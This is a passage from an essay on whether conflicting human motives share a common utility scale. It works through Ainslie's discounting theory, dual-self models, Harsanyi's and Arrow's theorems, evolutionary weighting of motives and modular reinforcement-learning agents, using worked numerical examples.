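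Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, tried to predict when people would reverse their preferences. They estimated each person's discount rates for hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, worked out the delays at which that person should reverse, and then asked about those delays. The 107 participants hardly ever reversed. They mostly took the smaller sum both times, so they were more impatient than either the hyperbolic or the exponential formula predicted. The test was demanding because its delays averaged four and a half years, compared with about four months for the delays used to estimate the rates. The hyperbolic formula predicted the choices better for about 70% of the participants, but an exponential curve fitted the data as a whole better.

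A more basic problem is that asking somebody about two different delays is not the same as asking once, waiting, and asking again. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) asked twice in *Four days later in Cincinnati*. In one of their studies, as described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 201 Americans chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks. They chose again three weeks later, when the $20 was available at once. Just as many people became more patient as became less patient, and slightly fewer took the $20 than before. This result is awkward for Ainslie, who says that people regularly reverse their preferences when experimenters offer money over weeks, months or years. With only a dollar at stake, there was perhaps little temptation to resist, but then the theory needs to explain which rewards are tempting enough.

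Many economists think the cause is imminence or arousal. In the version David Laibson popularized, a person discounts exponentially but gives an extra boost to imminent rewards. Ainslie objects that people who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years often don't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Neither pair includes an imminent reward to boost. Some lapses, such as putting off a tax return, also usually involve little arousal.

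The exact discount curve matters less to the question of a common currency than it does to an economist, because a hyperbola, two exponential rates or a boost for imminent rewards would each put the party and the essay on one scale and still let the student change her mind on Thursday. The findings of Read and colleagues are a bigger problem for Ainslie, because if people switch equally often in both directions, something other than steep discounting is causing it.

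### Making a rule for every Thursday

On these numbers the student would plan to write every week and go out every week. Ainslie thinks people escape this by treating one choice as standing for many. Suppose she faces the same choice on four Thursdays in a row, and decides about all of them on the first Thursday evening. The four parties are worth

3 + 3/8 + 3/15 + 3/22 ≈ 3.71

and the four essays are worth

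10/5 + 10/12 + 10/19 + 10/26 ≈ 3.74.

Added together, the essays are worth slightly more than the parties, although the party is worth more than the essay on each Thursday evening taken by itself. Distant rewards keep more of their value under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting, so the later marks add enough to put the essays ahead. With a single exponential rate, adding more Thursdays would raise both totals in the same proportion, and the parties would stay ahead.

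Ainslie reports that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this effect on undergraduates. Some students chose between a smaller, sooner sum of money and a larger, later one on five occasions several days apart. Others made all five choices at the start, and far more of them took the larger sums. The same thing happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats waited for a larger amount of sugar water more often when one choice settled the next three trials. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so bundling seems to work through the discounting itself.

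Outside a laboratory, the student doesn't have to decide about four Thursdays at once. She can go to tonight's party and promise to write on the other three, which is worth 3 + 1.74 = 4.74 and beats both of the other plans. She has reason to treat the four evenings as a single choice only if she doubts that promise. Ainslie proposes that she takes tonight's choice as evidence of what she'll do later. If she goes out tonight, she'll expect to go out next week too, and so to lose the whole series of marks. A personal rule, such as "I write on Thursdays", makes each evening's choice evidence of whether she'll write on later ones.

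Ainslie compares the student's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game repeats, players can cooperate because each fears retaliation. The student's future selves can't punish her for going to tonight's party, but if she goes, next Thursday's self will have less reason to believe in the rule, and so less reason to keep it. These selves all want good marks in the long run and disagree only about which of them may break the rule.

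Monterosso devised a thought experiment to isolate this kind of motive. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her future smoking is uncertain and this cigarette might be a sign of it. A little experimental evidence also supports this idea. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who made their five choices separately, that each choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who chose separately without being told this, though less patient than those who made all five choices at once.

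People can find loopholes in such rules. A drinker may reason that New Year's Eve doesn't count, then that birthdays don't, then Saturdays. Ainslie suggests that this is why giving up cigarettes or alcohol altogether works more often than dieting, since there is a clear line between some drinking and none but not between enough dinner and too much.

If the student's choice depends on whether she sees tonight as an exception, nobody can predict it from her incentives alone, as Ainslie accepts. This weakens the theory, because a defender can then explain almost any lapse afterwards by supposing that she had a loophole in mind.

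### Planners, doers and dual selves

Economists have tended to divide the person more sharply. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) asked, among other things, why people used Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed their answer among Thaler's main contributions when it awarded him the economics prize. In their model, a person consists of one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period, so an unrestrained first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it all. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers and can restrain them with rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or with guilt.

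Suppose the student has £100 to last two weeks. Let each doer's satisfaction be the square root of what it spends, and let the planner add the two together. If the first doer spends everything, the total is 10. Spending £50 a week would raise it to about 14.1, and she can achieve that by asking her parents to send the money in two halves. Guilt is less effective because it spoils the first week's spending. If guilt takes away about 0.07 of satisfaction for every pound, the first doer stops at about £50 but enjoys it only half as much as it would without guilt, and the total is roughly 10.6, barely more than with no self-control at all.

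The doers share no goal, and none would give up a penny for another to spend. Only the planner has a scale for trading this week's satisfaction against next week's. So the model contains a common currency, but the doers, who do the spending, don't use it.

In Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), the two sides have much more in common. The long-run self and the short-run selves value tonight's outcomes in exactly the same way and differ only about the future, which a short-run self ignores. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers utility for both.

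Suppose the party is worth 3 to the student tonight and writing is worth nothing tonight, but her long-run self values Monday's mark at 6.6. If resisting the party takes 3 off that value, writing is worth 3.6 overall and she stays in. If she has a lot on her mind and resisting takes off 4.5, writing is worth 2.1 and she goes out. If somebody cancelled the party, she would get the full 6.6, so she has a reason to want it cancelled. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the contest between the selves has the same outcome as a single agent solving one maximisation problem that includes a cost of self-control. They add that the model could equally well describe a single self with two interacting subsystems.

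Even so, this single agent need not have a fixed ranking of essays, films and parties. Suppose resisting temptation lowers her total by a third of the square of the pleasure she gives up tonight, so that resisting the party still lowers it by 3. Suppose she could also work for an hour and then watch a film, which is worth 1 tonight and 4.5 later. With no party, resisting the film lowers her total by only a third of a unit, so writing all evening is worth about 6.3 and she prefers it to the film, at 5.5. With a party to resist, writing falls to 3.6 and the film to about 4.2, so she switches from writing to the film even though she doesn't go to the party.

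Ainslie objects that both models leave the source of the controlling side's strength unexplained. They also seem to require a fixed division of roles, but the same motive can act as planner and doer at once. Someone plotting revenge has to restrain an urge to panic, while a longer-term interest in being on good terms with people has to restrain the plot. Self-control can also be easy. Ainslie cites Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. That fits a firm personal rule better than effort that grows with the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine found a different fault in their own earlier work. In *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves* (2009), they accept that a short-run self with a fixed horizon can't explain why delay affects choices gradually, so they let the short-run selves last for random lengths of time.

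### Which lapses would count against a common currency?

A reversal of preference isn't necessarily akrasia. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock but meat when he sits down to eat. He has no reason to commit himself to fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. The student is akratic in Davidson's sense only if she still judges, as she leaves for the party, that writing would be better.

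Ainslie's theory allows for that. She might judge the evening as it looked on Monday, or by the undiscounted values of 10 and 3, while her choice follows Thursday's values of 2 and 3. She would then have two rankings and act on only one. No single utility function could represent both what she judges and what she does, but her motives could still compete in one currency. So strict akrasia isn't evidence against a common currency if nearness explains why she chose the option she judged worse. Giving away her ticket on Tuesday isn't evidence against one either, because a person with only one currency might do that for the reasons Ainslie gives.

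Lapses that delay can't explain would be better evidence against a common currency. Suppose every reward will arrive next Saturday, and the student has learned nothing new and faces no stronger temptation. If she would skip a party for two extra marks when she is in the library but demands six when she is in her room, or if her preferences run in a circle, no discount curve can make her choices consistent. Her choices would then not fit one scale, though her brain might still be using a single scale that assigns different values to the same reward in different rooms.

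A lapse would cast doubt on the inner scale as well only if it were insensitive to the stakes. If she went out whether the essay was worth one mark or her whole degree, and however dull the party was, her behaviour would look less like a bad bargain and more like the sea slug's closed mouth. The fairest tests would be choices that set no precedent for her, because a defender of Ainslie's theory couldn't then explain a surprising choice as a loophole in one of her rules.

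## When can several motives be combined into one utility function?

Ainslie's theory puts all the student's motives on one scale from the start, because it counts whatever inclines her towards an option as reward. Suppose instead that she has two subagents, Marks and Company, each with its own scale. Marks scores the essay 10, sleep 2 (she could get up early and write something) and the party 0. Company scores the party 8, sleep 3 (she would be better company tomorrow) and the essay 0. If we add the scores, the essay gets 10, the party 8 and sleep 5, so she should stay in and write.

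Doubling Company's numbers changes none of its preferences, but the party now scores 16 and wins. Adding 100 to each of Company's scores would raise all three totals equally, so the zeros of the two scales don't affect the result. The winner depends on the relative size of the units, and nothing in either motive determines how its unit compares with the other's.

Let *w* be the weight on Company's original numbers. The totals are then

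essay = 10, party = 8*w*, sleep = 2 + 3*w*.

The party beats the essay when *w* is above 1.25. Sleep never comes first, because it beats the party only when *w* is below 0.4 and the essay only when *w* is above about 2.7. Sleep is a poor compromise even though it ranks second for both motives. A coin toss between the essay and the party is worth 5 on average to Marks and 4 to Company, while sleep is worth only 2 and 3. We can therefore rule out sleep without an exchange rate, but we need one to choose between the essay and the party.

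One common remedy is to rescale each motive's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The essay and the party then tie at 1, with sleep at 0.575. This only sets *w* to 1.25, and it makes the weights depend on which other options are available. Suppose a friend also offers the student a concert ticket, which scores 0 on Marks and 16 on Company. The concert is now the 1 on Company's scale, so the party drops to 0.5 and falls below the essay, even though the original scores for both are unchanged.

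### What Harsanyi proved

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to supply the missing exchange rate. Harsanyi was thinking of a society and its members, but Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other wholes to which it might apply, such as a family, or a person acting on behalf of their future selves. In terms of motives, it has three premises:

1. Each motive's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility.
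2. The person's preferences over gambles obey them too.
3. The person respects unanimity. If every motive finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the person, and if some motive also prefers it, the person prefers it.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good, like the spinner that the student found as good as the party. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which of them is better. If all three premises hold, the person maximises a weighted sum of the motives' utilities, with positive weights.

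Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. They divide fruit between two people, but the steps work just as well for two motives. Let each motive's scale run from 0 to 1, and write (*a*, *b*) for an evening worth *a* to Marks and *b* to Company. Set the student's own utility *U* at 0 for an evening that is worthless to both motives and at 1 for an evening that is perfect for both. Then compare two coin tosses:

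- heads (*a*, *b*), tails (0, 0)
- heads (*a*, 0), tails (0, *b*)

Either toss gives Marks an even chance of *a* and Company an even chance of *b*. Both motives are indifferent, so the student must be too, and it follows that

*U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*).

Next, Marks is indifferent between (*a*, 0) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability *a* and (0, 0) otherwise. Company gets nothing in any of these cases. The student must therefore be indifferent again, which means that *U*(*a*, 0) is *a* times *U*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Company, so

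*U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(1, 0) × *a* + *U*(0, 1) × *b*.

That is a weighted sum, in which the weight on Marks, *U*(1, 0), is the utility that the student herself gives to an evening that is perfect for Marks and worthless for Company. Suppose she would trade that evening for a gamble between an evening that is perfect for both and one that is worthless for both, but only if the chance of the perfect evening is at least 60%. Then the weight is 0.6.

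So the theorem recovers the weights from the whole person's preferences, which it assumes are coherent, rather than deriving them from her motives. If her preferences are circular, premise 2 is false and the theorem doesn't apply to her. If they are coherent, weights exist, but they could have come from her genes, her upbringing or a resolution she made last week.

Philosophers have disagreed about how the theorem relates to comparisons between people's utilities. John Broome argued that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought that they followed from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who holds that it neither presupposes nor implies them. In their view, adding one person's good directly to another's would make no more sense than adding a length to a mass. Instead, we add amounts on the scale of the whole. Harsanyi thought that a rational person must act as if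 they made the comparisons, just as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. For motives, Harsanyi's view supports at most the claim that the student's choices fit one scale.

The exact form of the unanimity premise also matters. Harsanyi's original version required only that the whole be indifferent whenever all the parts are. With two motives and three options, this requirement may not restrict the whole's preferences. Suppose the student's own utilities are 1 for sleep and 0 for both the essay and the party. Her preferences fit a weighted sum of the original scores, but the weights are about −0.24 on Marks and −0.29 on Company, as though she were working against both motives. The stronger premise excludes these preferences because it requires her to prefer the coin toss to sleep, as both motives do.

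### Do the premises hold inside one person?

Some subagents probably don't have preferences that obey the axioms. A phone habit, for example, doesn't seem to have any preference between a guaranteed night's sleep and a given chance of a party, so the first premise fits planners better than habits.

Much of the theorem still holds if the only problem is that some preferences are missing. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon allow gaps in the preferences of both the parts and the whole, and replace the single weighted sum with a set of them. For example, the student might find any *w* between 1 and 1.5 acceptable. The essay beats the party by 10 to 8 when *w* is 1 but loses by 10 to 12 when *w* is 1.5, so she has no preference between them. She prefers both to sleep, because both beat sleep at every weight in the range.

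Unanimity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Hänni thinks that a human mind probably has some preferences that don't belong to any of its subagents. Suppose the student faces the two coin tosses again, with *a* and *b* both at 1. One toss gives her an evening that is either perfect for both motives or worthless to both. The other always gives her an evening that is perfect for one motive and worthless to the other. She might well prefer the second toss because the evening is sure to be good for something, even though Marks and Company are each indifferent between the tosses. No weighted sum of the two would then fit her preferences, but a single utility function still could. For example, if her utility is the larger of *a* and *b*, the safer toss is worth 1 and the riskier one 0.5. The failure of unanimity would therefore show that her motives don't simply add up, but not that they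 lack a common currency.

Unanimity can also mislead if the motives have different beliefs, as Sotala's subagents often do. Suppose the student could work at a friend's house. If the house is quiet, the evening is worth 10 to Marks and nothing to Company. If it is full of people, the evening is worth 8 to Company and nothing to Marks. Marks is 90% sure that it will be quiet, and Company is 90% sure that it will be full, so Marks expects 9 from the house and Company expects 7.2. Both therefore prefer the house to working in the library with a friend, which is worth 6 to Marks and 5 to Company. But if their scores count equally, the library is worth 11 in total and the house at most 10. The two motives agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the house. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by taking the probabilities as given.

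### Voting among motives

If the strengths of different motives really can't be compared, each motive can contribute only a ranking, and the student might let them vote. Suppose her friend will be in the library for part of the evening, so that Company now puts the essay above sleep, and add a third motive, Rest, which would rather relax at a party than write:

| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
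|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | essay | sleep | party |
| Company | party | essay | sleep |
| Rest | sleep | party | essay |

Suppose three motives, Marks, Company and Rest, each rank writing an essay, going to a party and sleeping. Marks and Company rank the essay above sleep, Marks and Rest rank sleep above the party, and Company and Rest rank the party above the essay. Each motive's ranking is consistent, but the majority preference is cyclic. The Marquis de Condorcet found this paradox in elections in 1785. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain why people's own preferences are sometimes cyclic, and Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give a similar explanation of inconsistent choices.

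A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents, once more translated from people to motives, a rule for combining rankings should meet five conditions:

1. It works whatever the motives' rankings are.
2. It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
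3. If every motive prefers one option to another, so does the person.
4. No motive is a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always become the person's, whatever the others prefer.
5. How the person ranks two options depends only on how each motive ranks those two.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second condition. A fixed order of priority, like the one that the sea slug's hormone imposes, makes a dictator of one motive. (If the person may leave some options unranked, the motives could also share power by holding vetoes.)

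Adding up weighted scores violates Arrow's fifth condition, which is the one to give up if strengths are comparable. Suppose Company becomes twice as strong, by a standard that also applies to Marks. Each motive still ranks the essay and the party as before, but the party now wins by 16 to 10, a reversal that the condition forbids. But if we know how strong each motive's preference is, we have no reason to ignore it. The sum also respects the sensible part of the condition, because a concert ticket doesn't change the totals for the essay and the party.

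Measuring each motive's strength on its own scale isn't enough, though. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if we can measure each party's gains but can't compare them with anyone else's. Comparisons between parties can avoid it, and they needn't be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that rough grades such as "good" and "poor" can be enough, provided that "good" means the same from every judge.

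Arrow's theorem also leaves room for people without comparable motives to avoid cyclic preferences. In the original scores, Company ranked sleep above the essay. If we line up the options as essay, sleep, party, each motive has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved that an odd number of voters with preferences of this kind never produce a majority cycle. With Rest voting for sleep, sleep would win. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) reaches a similar result for values that leave some options unranked. Combining such values is impossible in general, but a little agreement among the person's values is enough to make it possible.

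Arrow's conclusion is compatible with Harsanyi's. Harsanyi starts with one set of motives in one coherent person and shows that some weighting of the motives fits that person's preferences, while Arrow asks for a rule that would work whatever the motives preferred. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this is the wrong thing to ask of moral values, because a value such as kindness, unlike a voter, can't change how it ranks the options. Her objection is much weaker for subagents, because their rankings can change. Rest may rank the party first on Tuesday and last on Thursday, and the student needs some way to handle both rankings.

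There are also versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of rankings. But they assume that whenever the same motives line up on the same sides, the same side must win, and hardly anybody decides like that. For example, if Company beats Marks when the choice is between a wedding and a worksheet, it must also beat Marks when the choice is between a coffee and a final exam.

### When the weights change

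Harsanyi's weights are constant, while Sotala's vary with the situation. Whether the student still has a utility function when the weights vary depends on what they vary with.

Suppose Company's weight is 1 in a week when she has already seen her friends and 1.5 in a lonely week. She writes in the sociable week and goes out in the lonely one. These choices are coherent, because one function can cover both weeks if we treat a party after a lonely week and a party after a sociable one as different options, worth 12 and 8. The function can also predict her choices, because we can find out how lonely her week has been before we see what she does on Thursday.

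Choices can look irrational when nobody tracks changes in the chooser's state. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding an inferior option changed what starlings chose, which researchers often take as a sign of inconsistent preferences. They traced the change to the birds' bodily state. Experimenters can't describe the options to starlings, so the birds have to learn about them by repeated exposure, and different sets of options can leave them in different states by the time of the test.

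This explanation has limits. The student has one utility function over time only if she values each option by the state she will be in when she gets it. Suppose she is lonely on Monday and accepts six invitations for a week when she knows she'll be sick of company. She is applying Monday's weights to evenings when they won't hold. When those evenings come, she'll wish she had refused, much as Ainslie's student changes her mind on Thursday.

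Weights that depend on the menu (the set of options on offer) are harder to fit into one utility function. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) includes an example of Sen's in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and the host eats the other. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but when offered both apples, politely takes the small one, so the choices form a cycle. The usual remedy removes the cycle by describing the options more finely, so that taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one counts as a different option from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

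Unfortunately, redescribing the options in this way can make anyone's preferences transitive, so requiring transitivity no longer rules anything out. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb who wants only a high return, but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb has no good reason for this. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options, he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences become transitive.

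Broome, who raised this problem, proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness makes that kind of difference, and Herb's whim presumably doesn't. Filipović objects that this test can't settle intermediate cases. For example, somebody might turn down a mountaineering trip, knowing he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and feel silly. We can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome unless we have already decided whether the preference is rational. James Dreier suggested asking people about imaginary choices instead, such as one between mountaineering and the kind of evening at home that follows turning down a trip to Rome. Mamou replies that somebody could have a good reason for cyclic choices and still fail Dreier's test.

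These philosophers want to know which preferences are rational, which is harder to settle than when a finer description helps to show that somebody has a utility function. It helps only if it predicts choices we haven't yet seen. If politeness explains the guest's choice, the guest should take the big apple when the host has already eaten. Calling Herb's shares "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" doesn't help us predict what he would do if somebody offered him Toyota. By this test, menu dependence is sometimes harmless. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a party changed how the student ranked writing and a film, but the cost of self-control that explains this change also predicts that she would like the party cancelled.

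Framing, the way someone describes an option, rarely passes this test. Suppose Company's weight falls when the student hears that half the guests have refused, but not when she hears that half have accepted. Both descriptions fit the same party, and she would probably be embarrassed to learn that the wording had decided how she spent her evening. If we listed the party twice and gave each description its own utility, the function would describe her reactions to the wording, but it wouldn't give an exchange rate between company and marks.

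### Utility over whole histories

If we keep describing options more finely, each one eventually becomes a complete history of the world. Hänni takes outcomes to be complete histories, which is convenient for proving theorems. But if we allow any utility function over histories, every possible way of behaving maximises one of them. Suppose we give a utility of 1 to every history in which the student always does what she would actually do in each situation, and 0 to all the others. Her actual behaviour then maximises utility at every moment, because any departure from it leads to a 0. Her choices can't contradict each other, because she never faces the same history twice. We can construct a utility function for a stone in the same way, by giving a 1 to every history in which it lies where it is until something moves it.

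Utility functions sometimes need to take the past into account. If the student promised on Monday to come to the party, missing it on Thursday is worse than it would otherwise have been, and a function of Thursday's events alone would leave that out. But the claim that she has a utility function is informative only if we limit the function in advance. Suppose we record her choices on thirty evenings when the stakes for Marks and Company varied widely. A function with a separate entry for each evening would fit whatever she did. If a single value of *w* fits all thirty choices, however, we have learned something about her, because most sets of thirty choices would not fit any value of *w*.

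### Reading the function off the choices

In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds imagines an agent who wants both income and love, with no meaningful way to translate amounts of one into amounts of the other. An economist may reply that the agent's choices between them define the exchange rate. Edmonds answers that this is circular, because a utility function is supposed to explain and predict choices, and it can't explain a choice if we know the function only from that choice. Insisting that the function includes every benefit doesn't help, because the dispute is about whether one function can include them all.

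It is circular to infer a utility function from someone's choices and then use it to explain those same choices, but an economist can avoid this by using choices in one setting to predict choices in another. Edmonds accepts this and doubts only that the predictions succeed in general. The paper deliberately leaves the empirical evidence aside, so it shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that anybody lacks a utility function.

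It gives two reasons for doubt. One is that people sometimes switch back and forth between two courses of action while their circumstances barely change, as though they were trying out different views of what their goals are. But an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty may switch in the same way even if its hunger and thirst compete on one scale.

The other is chess. Early in a game, players can't work out which moves will win, so they go by rough indicators such as how many pieces they have, how far their pawns have advanced and how much time is left on the clock. How much a player will give up on one of these to gain on another varies with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off results from the player's decision rather than explaining it.

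Chess is an odd choice of example because players have an obvious common currency in their chances of winning. An extra pawn matters more in some positions than in others, so anyone who cared only about winning would keep changing how much weight to give it. Edmonds replies that winning is too remote a goal to guide an opening move. But a conventional chess program chooses moves using a single score for each position, and that score also depends on where the pieces are.

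Edmonds's best point is that a player's trade-off might vary even between two games that have reached the same position against the same opponent. Fatigue or something learned since the last game could explain a few such cases. But if the student's weights varied like that when her options, the stakes and her week were the same, her choices would fit one function only if each choice were described by its date.

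## Did natural selection give the motives a common scale?

Edmonds objected that an exchange rate inferred from someone's choices can't explain those same choices. Biologists can avoid this problem, at least for animals. If natural selection set the relative weights of an animal's motives, a biologist who knows how the animal lives can work out what those weights should be before watching it choose.

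The argument that selection gave the motives a common scale starts from fitness. Feeding, courting and hiding all affect how many descendants an animal leaves, and a heritable tendency that raises that number will tend to spread. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Spurrett quotes, called fitness "a natural and genuinely one-dimensional scale" and found utility artificial by comparison. McNamara and Houston were also thinking of fitness when they called for a common currency in 1986.

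Suppose a bird has 25 days to divide between feeding and courting. Let *x* days of feeding add 6√*x* to its fitness, and let the remaining days of courting add 8√(25 − *x*), so that each extra day of either activity adds less than the one before. The best division is nine days of feeding and 16 of courting, which gives

6 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 50.

At that point, a little more time in either activity adds fitness at a rate of 1 unit a day. A bird that fed for 16 days and courted for nine would score only 48. For that bird, a little more feeding would add 0.75 units a day and a little more courting 1.33, so it would gain by feeding less and courting more. If its appetite is too strong compared with its sexual desire, and its descendants inherit this, selection should shift the balance over the generations until the two rates match.

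The weights needn't be constant. Suppose a meal is worth 0.05 offspring and carries a 1% risk that a predator kills the animal. A young animal that can expect ten more offspring loses an average of 0.1 offspring by taking the risk, so it should go hungry. An old animal that can expect only two loses 0.02, so it should eat. Fear should therefore count for more in the young animal, though expected offspring is the common scale in both cases. This is the reasoning behind Sotala's claim that evolution has weighted our subagents' bids to maximise fitness on average.

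Some of the evidence is impressive. In many bird species, clutch size is close to what would maximise the parents' lifetime reproductive success. This involves a trade-off, because a larger clutch means less food for each chick and less left over for later broods. But Spurrett points out that behavioural ecologists have had most of their successes in restricted areas such as foraging, where they can measure something simpler than fitness, like the net rate at which an animal takes in energy. They have made much less headway on the conflicts for which a common currency would matter most, which are how animals divide their effort between food, mates and safety, or over a whole life.

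### What selection can leave out

Even if animals made every trade-off perfectly, fitness would be only an ultimate currency, a scale that an observer could use to describe their behaviour. Selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants, whatever mechanism produces it. The sea slug needs only a hormone to stop it eating its own eggs. Clutch size may be similar, since Spurrett sees little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a bird would change how many eggs it lays. A finely balanced trade-off therefore need not involve anything an economist would call a choice.

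The bird with 25 days could manage with a clock that switched it from feeding to courting after day nine. It would divide its time as well as possible without comparing food with mates. But the clock would work badly in a year when food was scarce, and a bird that could respond to many conditions would need either a great many special rules or some way of comparing its needs. A changeable environment therefore makes an inner scale more likely, though it also makes the comparison harder. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective*, a 2019 paper on how animals implement their decisions, argues that trading off many needs in a complex environment takes a lot of computation, and that most models leave this out and produce a simple rule for each context.

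Selection also has to work through cues that an animal can detect. A bird cannot count its future descendants, but it can taste sugar, feel cold and see a hawk. Motives that respond to such cues are proxies for fitness, and they promote it only while the cues remain reliable. *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (Azara Blog, 2005) summarises a 2005 lecture in which the evolutionary biologist David Haig noted that selection fits organisms to past environments, can use only the genetic variation available, and has little effect where selective forces are weak.

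That last limit matters even in an unchanging environment. If the bird fed for ten days instead of nine, it would lose less than 0.1% of its fitness. Selection barely favors one set of weights over another when both are close to the best balance, so it should leave the weights only roughly right.

When the environment changes, the weights can be badly wrong and still be consistent. Suppose a taste for sweetness evolved when sweet food reliably supplied scarce energy, and a person will give up ten minutes of company for a certain amount of sweetness. If she makes the same trade for an equally sweet drink with no calories, her exchange rate hasn't changed, but it no longer reflects how much the drink and the company contribute to her fitness.

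Some conflicts are too new for selection to have set a rate for them. The student's ancestors had company and needed sleep, but they didn't have essays to write. Her desire for good marks must have drawn on older motives, such as a concern for status, or come from what she has learned from other people.

### Conflict in a brain built for one purpose

Inner conflict could survive natural selection, even though an animal with conflicting motives seems worse off than one that decides smoothly. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best structure can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even when the system as a whole has a single purpose and selection acts only on the whole.

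Suppose, for example, that an animal finds a meal worth 1 or 3 units of fitness in a place where danger would reduce its fitness by 0, 2 or 4 units. Leaving has no effect on fitness, and all six combinations are equally likely. If the animal stays exactly when the meal would add more fitness than the danger would remove, it gains 5 units in total over the six cases.

Two simple units could make these decisions together. One detects only food and pushes the animal to stay, with a strength equal to the value of the meal. The other detects only danger and pushes the animal to leave, with a strength equal to the harm from staying. The units oppose each other whenever there is danger, but the stronger push is always toward the right choice.

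Now suppose that the danger unit can send only an on-or-off alarm. However the animal uses this signal, it can gain a total of at most 4 over the six cases. One of the best policies is a veto, under which the animal leaves whenever there is any danger. It misses the meal worth 3 when the danger is only 2, but it never stays when it should leave. The conflicting units used a common currency when their signals were graded, but under the veto no meal is good enough to outweigh any danger, so the animal has no exchange rate between them.

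Livnat and Pippenger show that an optimal system can contain inner conflict under the limits they assume. They don't establish that human brains are optimal or that the student's quarrel with herself arose in this way. But their result undermines the inference that inner conflict means a lack of common purpose.

### One learner or several?

Computer simulations allow a more direct comparison. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which researchers use to model animals, the rewards depend on the state of the learner's body. Each need has a set point, such as a desirable level of water, and the learner gets a reward for any step that brings its levels closer to their set points. The usual version combines all the needs into one number before any learning happens.

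Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared this with a divided learner. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent's four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step. An agent had 30,000 steps to learn to keep these levels near the set point.

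One kind of agent was a single neural network that learned from a combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, with about as many adjustable parameters in total (1.09 million). All four received the same information, but each learned only from changes in the level of its own need. Each network estimated the long-run reward from every possible move. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and nearly always made the move with the highest total.

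Learners of this kind usually begin with a period of random moves, so that they don't settle too early on a mediocre routine. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The divided agent matched or beat the best single networks after only one random step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also served as exploration for the others, so that when thirst determined where the agent went, the network for hunger learned about places that hunger would never have led it to.

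Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the four levels at 20, higher than either agent had ever experienced. The single network's other levels were disrupted and didn't clearly recover, while the divided agent kept its own steady. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the same researchers extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Divided agents again explored without being made to, coped better with change and kept meeting their needs as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers think this may help explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

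The test with the fixed level is less telling than it looks. The single network's rewards came from reductions in

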